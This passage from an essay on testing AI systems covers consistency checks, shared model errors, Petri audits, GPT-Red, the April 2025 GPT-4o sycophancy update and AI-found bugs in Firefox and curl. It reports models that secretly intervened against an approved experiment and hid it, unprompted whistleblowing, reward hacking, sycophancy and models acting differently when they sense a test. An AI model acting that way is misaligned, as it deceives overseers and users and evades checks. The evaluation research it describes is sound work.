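| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
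| Paraphrased questions get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Figures such as world records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

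−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a small change in probability makes a large change in the odds. If a profit of 0.01 or more counts as a violation, OpenAI's o1-mini broke this rule on 58% of question pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those based on news articles.

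Newer systems still have this problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web searches. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, had a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to missing that total by about 22 percentage points. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simpler measures, so the result depends heavily on which check is used.

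Language models also help set up many of these tests. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write related questions and check that they had the intended logical relation. If GPT-4o accepts two questions with different deadlines as opposites, the test will flag a forecaster whose answers are reasonable.

Consistency and accuracy are only loosely connected. In one of Paleka and colleagues' datasets, the correlation between violations of a rule about conditional probabilities and forecasting error was 0.92. In the other, the correlation for the rule about opposites was −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of making forecasts consistent. A language model without special training removed every violation but increased the forecasting error by 4%.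 Their trained model left some inconsistencies but reduced the error by 9%.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A model that always gives the same wrong answer passes any test that only requires its answers to match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed experiments that sampled 50 answers to each question from older OpenAI models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results.

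Comparing the answers of different models, a form of differential testing, is of limited help because models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for which company made each model. Disagreement still proves that at least one model is wrong when a question has only one correct answer, but not when several answers are acceptable.

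In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) worked out how much shared error a comparison can reveal. They use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, a tester can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", the tester can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth by comparing their verdicts.

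In a worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. These contradictions reveal only 6 of the 10 shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the verdicts alone can guarantee a higher count, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict the same but turn agreement on the true claim into a shared error.

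Researchers tested 15 open models on several datasets, adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, but contradictions could establish only that 2% to 11% was false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated. In tests based on the models' internal activity, however, such pairing changed the rate at which both models accepted a false claim by less than one percentage point.

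### Tests that preserve a fault

Regression tests can record an existing fault as the expected behavior. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries. They kept only faults that the libraries' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Then they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

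Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. For example, one fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test passed only if it did. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Test generators would usually discard even these, or change them to pass, because they fail on the current code.

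When Charoosaei and colleagues carried the bad tests through later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% still required the faulty behavior at the end. A developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

These experiments tested ordinary software, but the same could happen with a language model. If a team saves last month's replies as the expected ones, any flattering reply among them becomes the standard, and a more honest reply from the next version counts as a failure. Comparing versions can still show which replies someone should read, for example when the new version praises weak essays twice as often as the old one. Deciding whether the change is for the worse requires a specification or a judge, as it does when testing a single version.

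### Properties that code can check exactly

Segura and colleagues distinguish metamorphic relations, which connect several runs of a program, from invariants, which must hold in every run. A few invariants for language models are simple enough to check with code, without comparing outputs or using a judge. For example, a tester can record the tools an AI agent calls and flag any call to a forbidden one, such as a tool that deletes customer accounts. A tester can also put a secret string of 32 random letters in the model's instructions and search every reply for it. A reply is extremely unlikely to contain that string by accident.

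Like a sanitizer, these checks raise very few false alarms, but they detect only the exact event that the tester described. They would miss a model that leaks the secret backwards or with a space between the letters, or an agent that deletes an account with a database command instead of the forbidden tool. The tester can add a check for each of these cases, but only after thinking of it. The rule can also be wrong, as when a ban on deleting accounts flags an agent that closes one at the owner's request.

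Most intended behavior can't be reduced to rules that code can check. Code can count the haikus in a reply or check a file's format, but it can't determine whether a summary is fair, whether medical advice is safe for a particular person, or whether a refusal was justified. A customer-service agent could keep a secret and avoid a forbidden tool on every run, and still tell a customer that a nonrefundable ticket is refundable.

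## Records of searches run in practice, on models and on software

Developers look for failures such as the false promise of a refund by simulating conversations and having a judge read them. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of this work. A researcher describes a situation to test in a "seed instruction", written in ordinary language. An auditor model fills in the details, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. The target model responds, and a judge scores the transcript.

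The judge reads the whole exchange, including the branches the auditor abandoned, and scores it on 19 dimensions, according to documentation by safety-research, the GitHub group that first hosted the tool. The dimensions include deception, sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions. People use the scores to find the most worrying transcripts and read them. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

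Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for misaligned behavior, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional, partly because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual cases. It considers a transcript of a model misbehaving informative regardless of the averages. A person can read the transcript to decide whether the model misbehaved, much as a developer can rerun an input to check that it crashes a program. The accuracy of the averages depends on the judge's scores for the transcripts that people don't read.

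### Whistleblowing and sabotage

In one group of Petri's tests, the target model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional organization. Its task is routine, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, but the files contain evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report the wrongdoing without being asked.

Anthropic then removed parts of the scenario one at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 out of 1 for whistleblowing and GPT-5 about 0.25. When the instructions no longer gave the models freedom to act on their own, GPT-5 fell below 0.05 and the other models also dropped to or near their lowest scores.

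The scores measure how readily a model blows the whistle, but whether 0.8 is worse than 0.25 depends on whether models should do so. Anthropic thinks AI whistleblowing could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers it generally inappropriate for current models, which often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it, and might leak private information. Someone who weighs those risks differently could accept every score and still rank the models in the opposite order.

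Some models also tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Those reports were mistakes on almost any view of whistleblowing. Because the conduct was harmless by design, these cases had a ground truth that the others lacked.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for new kinds of failure and read the transcripts themselves. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its managers approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly did something similar once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

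Google hasn't published a document on how Gemini should behave, so Lynch and colleagues compared its conduct with passages from Claude's Constitution, such as the one against secretly sabotaging a task. Another company's rules have no obvious authority over Gemini. That hardly matters when an agent falsifies an experiment and reports success, because any developer would probably object. It would matter for whistleblowing, where developers might disagree about what a model should do.

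They also warn against ranking models by these rates. They had adjusted the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different version might have made the others fail. Even for this version, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Making audits realistic

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and then a correct verdict on the transcript is weak evidence of what the model does for real users.

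Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) was meant to make the tests harder to recognize. A second language model checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The developers also revised the old seed instructions by hand and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. The rewrites and revised instructions together reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. This figure counts only suspicions that the models stated.

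As a side effect of the changes, several models took less unprompted initiative, which looked like better behavior. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that the temptation now often came later and among more mundane material, and that some models had missed it. The judge may have been right that nothing bad happened in those conversations, but the models hadn't faced the choice the test was about.

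Anthropic also cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other. If 20 of the 181 scenarios give a model a chance to deceive the user and it does so every time, its average deception score will be about 0.11. Doubling the number of such scenarios would roughly double the same model's score.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism more directly. They showed a judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, and it would be 50% if the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable. The researchers know which transcript is real, so they can check the judge's answers.

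The audits tested for reward hacking, in this case cheating on a coding task. The target model had to fix a bug so that the code passed an impossible test, without changing the test. Across 50 audits, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate didn't change significantly. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were large.

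That is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits, though 32.8% is well below 50%, and a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain whether it is in a test. Sonnet 4.5 also served as the auditor, the target model and the judge of both realism and cheating.

The subject of some scenarios reveals that they are tests. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 was also suspicious of real conversations that involved harmful requests, so part of a low win rate can come from the judge assuming that anything alarming is a test.

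### What the auditor has read

A later study, *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), found that giving the auditor a real codebase had a much larger effect on cheating. The study ran Petri with four pairings of auditor and target model, usually 20 times per condition, and three judges scored reward hacking from 1 to 10. In two pairings the models hardly cheated even without the codebase, so their scores had little room to fall. In the other two, the codebase cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8.

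The researchers also gave the auditor transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark, expecting it to learn the model's weaknesses. Scores for cheating rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But most of the increase remained when they supplied only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The auditor apparently learned more from a paragraph about what cheating looks like than from records of the target model. The transcripts did not produce this increase when the same behavior was framed differently.

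Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests. But the measured rate of reward hacking depended so heavily on the auditor's reading material that a single score from one configuration is weak evidence about the target model. Agreement among the three judges was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa) of 0.63 to 0.75.

Some audits failed in ways that could be mistaken for good behavior by the model being audited. In one, the auditor wrote its commands as plain text, so no audit took place, and the judges gave the lowest possible score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as auditor, ran into safety refusals in two of the three conditions for harmful compliance, and Slater and colleagues excluded those pairings from the analysis. This is better than scoring them, for the reason given earlier for reporting "unscoreable" as a separate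 outcome.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri in May 2026 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, because it wanted people to see the results as neutral. Anthropic had used Petri to assess each of its models since Sonnet 4.5, which performed best in the first trial. Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets users change the auditor and the target model separately and connects Petri to Bloom. An add-on called Dish runs coding agents inside the real software that surrounds them in normal use.

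Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The move removes a conflict of interest, but the oracle is still a language model applying a rubric.

### Filters in GPT-Red's reward

If a search supplies training data, a worthless finding costs more than a reviewer's time. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks on its other models, and used the results to make GPT-5.6 more robust. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they rewarded it. For requests that a model should refuse, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible.They added two filters to prevent judge hacking:

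- The first rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation.
- The second rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

The first filter excludes Rando and colleagues' "please repeat" attack, even when the user supplies the harmful text in another language. If the text is missing one step, someone still has to judge whether the filter applies, because the model would be adding something.

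The second filter narrows the search, since a real attacker can type things no ordinary user would. Both filters are small pieces of specification, because someone at OpenAI decided that these successes don't count.

GPT-Red also had to stay within limits on what an attacker could realistically change, and an attempt that broke them earned a reward of zero. Wallace and colleagues enforced these limits with ordinary code and language models, and judged the checks highly effective after a qualitative review. The language models used in the checks can make mistakes, so training could still reward a prompt that wrongly passes both the rubric and the checks.

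### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

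Before the release, results on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behavior, generally looked good. The small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching related problems.

Some expert testers, who talk with each new OpenAI model before its release, said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

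Users' approval is a poor oracle for sycophancy because many people like agreeable answers. It was also not an independent check on the GPT-4o update, which had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Approval therefore helped to produce the flaw and then counted as evidence that the update was good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first account, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

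The testers' impressions turned out to be right, but it's hard to know how much weight they deserved at the time, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that proved harmless. If that happened with every other release, their unease alone would have been weak evidence.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. OpenAI expects to keep learning about subtler problems, which nobody has thought to test for, from real use, as it did that weekend.

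### Bugs that a program can confirm

AI agents that search software for bugs have an advantage over all of these searches because they can often run the program and see what happens. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude to look for vulnerabilities and concentrated on memory corruption, which crashes and sanitizers can confirm.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the search of Firefox that produced the 112 reports mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first memory bug after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked it by hand, and by the time they had sent it to Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla soon asked for all the findings in bulk, without a manual check of each. According to Mozilla's engineers, small test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes made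 the reports trustworthy.

Mozilla confirmed all 112 reports as bugs but counted only 22 vulnerabilities among them, 14 of high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also reports 22 security flaws among more than 100 fixed bugs. Every report therefore identified a real bug, and about a fifth identified a vulnerability, if each vulnerability corresponds to one report. Ben Asher and colleagues hadn't claimed that every crash was a security problem.

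The same researchers asked Claude to turn the bugs into working attacks that could read and write a file on the target computer. Hundreds of attempts, costing about $4,000, produced working attacks for only two bugs, and only with some of the browser's normal protections switched off. These attacks left no doubt that the two bugs were vulnerabilities, but if a working attack had been required to report a vulnerability, at least 12 of the 14 high-severity ones would have gone unreported.

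Demonstrations can also reveal flaws other than memory errors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its search of open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. A program can accept a forged certificate without any memory error, but a tester can check for this flaw by presenting one and seeing whether the program accepts it.

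By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had estimated, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real ones. The reviewers began by trying to reproduce each finding, so the 90.6% applies to the findings before this check. Normally, only findings that passed it went to the software's maintainers.

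Some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic sent them 1,129. Others asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported in total.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found the low number of fixes odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers are overloaded, that it may be missing some unannounced fixes, and that most reports were still within the usual 90 days for a fix. Publishing details of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers, so outsiders can only check such figures slowly.

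### Reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of vulnerabilities. During 2025, people increasingly sent them plausible but worthless reports written with AI. LWN recounts how Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried to stop these reports. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Shaming people in public helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl stopped paying for reports at the start of 2026.

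By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports were no longer a problem. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. Between 15% and 16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of worthless reports. Many more described an ordinary bug. Maintainers still had to read six or seven reports for each vulnerability, and their total work had grown.

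In May, someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl for the project, as Stenberg describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but confirmation meant that the model had read the source code a second time. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

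### Comparing the confirmation rates

| Findings | Check before the verdict | Who gave the verdict | Real bugs | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | An input that crashes the program | Mozilla | 112 of 112 | 22 of 112 (20%) |
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects, top severity ratings | Reviewers tried to reproduce each one | Mostly outside security firms | Not separately reported | 1,587 of 1,752 (90.6%) |
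| Mythos on curl, "confirmed" vulnerabilities | A second reading of the code | curl's security team | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Reports sent to curl, spring 2026 | Varied | curl's security team | Not given | 15–16% |

The first row supports only the conclusion that a maintainer can accept a large batch of AI reports without trusting the model when a crash or sanitizer can confirm a bug. It doesn't show that executable confirmation explains the differences between the rows. The crash-tested reports to Firefox did about as well on vulnerabilities as the five findings on curl, and only slightly better than the reports strangers send to curl.

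Comparing the two Mythos rows seems more promising, since the model is the same or nearly so, but with only five findings, the 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from below 1% to about 72%. Curl is also one of the most heavily fuzzed and reviewed programs in its language, so its base rate of vulnerabilities is probably lower. A precision of 90% means the odds that a finding is real are 9 to 1. If real vulnerabilities were a twentieth as common among the places the model examined, those odds would fall to 0.45 to 1, a precision of 31%.

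Incentives probably account for much of the change in the reports curl received. According to *LWN*, people labeled every report critical because they hoped to be paid. The payments ended only weeks before the quality improved, but around the same time curl also changed the website it used for reports and the AI tools got better. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the newer reports included a working demonstration, so their improvement isn't evidence for or against requiring one. Anthropic's staff had a different incentive, because a batch of false reports to Mozilla would have embarrassed the company.

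The reviewers also differ, since a security firm may count a finding as valid once it reproduces it, while a maintainer also asks whether the project ever promised to prevent that behavior. A fairer test would attach the demonstrations to a random half of one agent's reports on one set of programs and have the same maintainers judge all the reports.

A demonstration would not have removed the three false positives in curl. They concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, so running the code could have produced the behavior predicted in the report. The security team rejected them because it knew that programmers should expect this behavior from the documentation.
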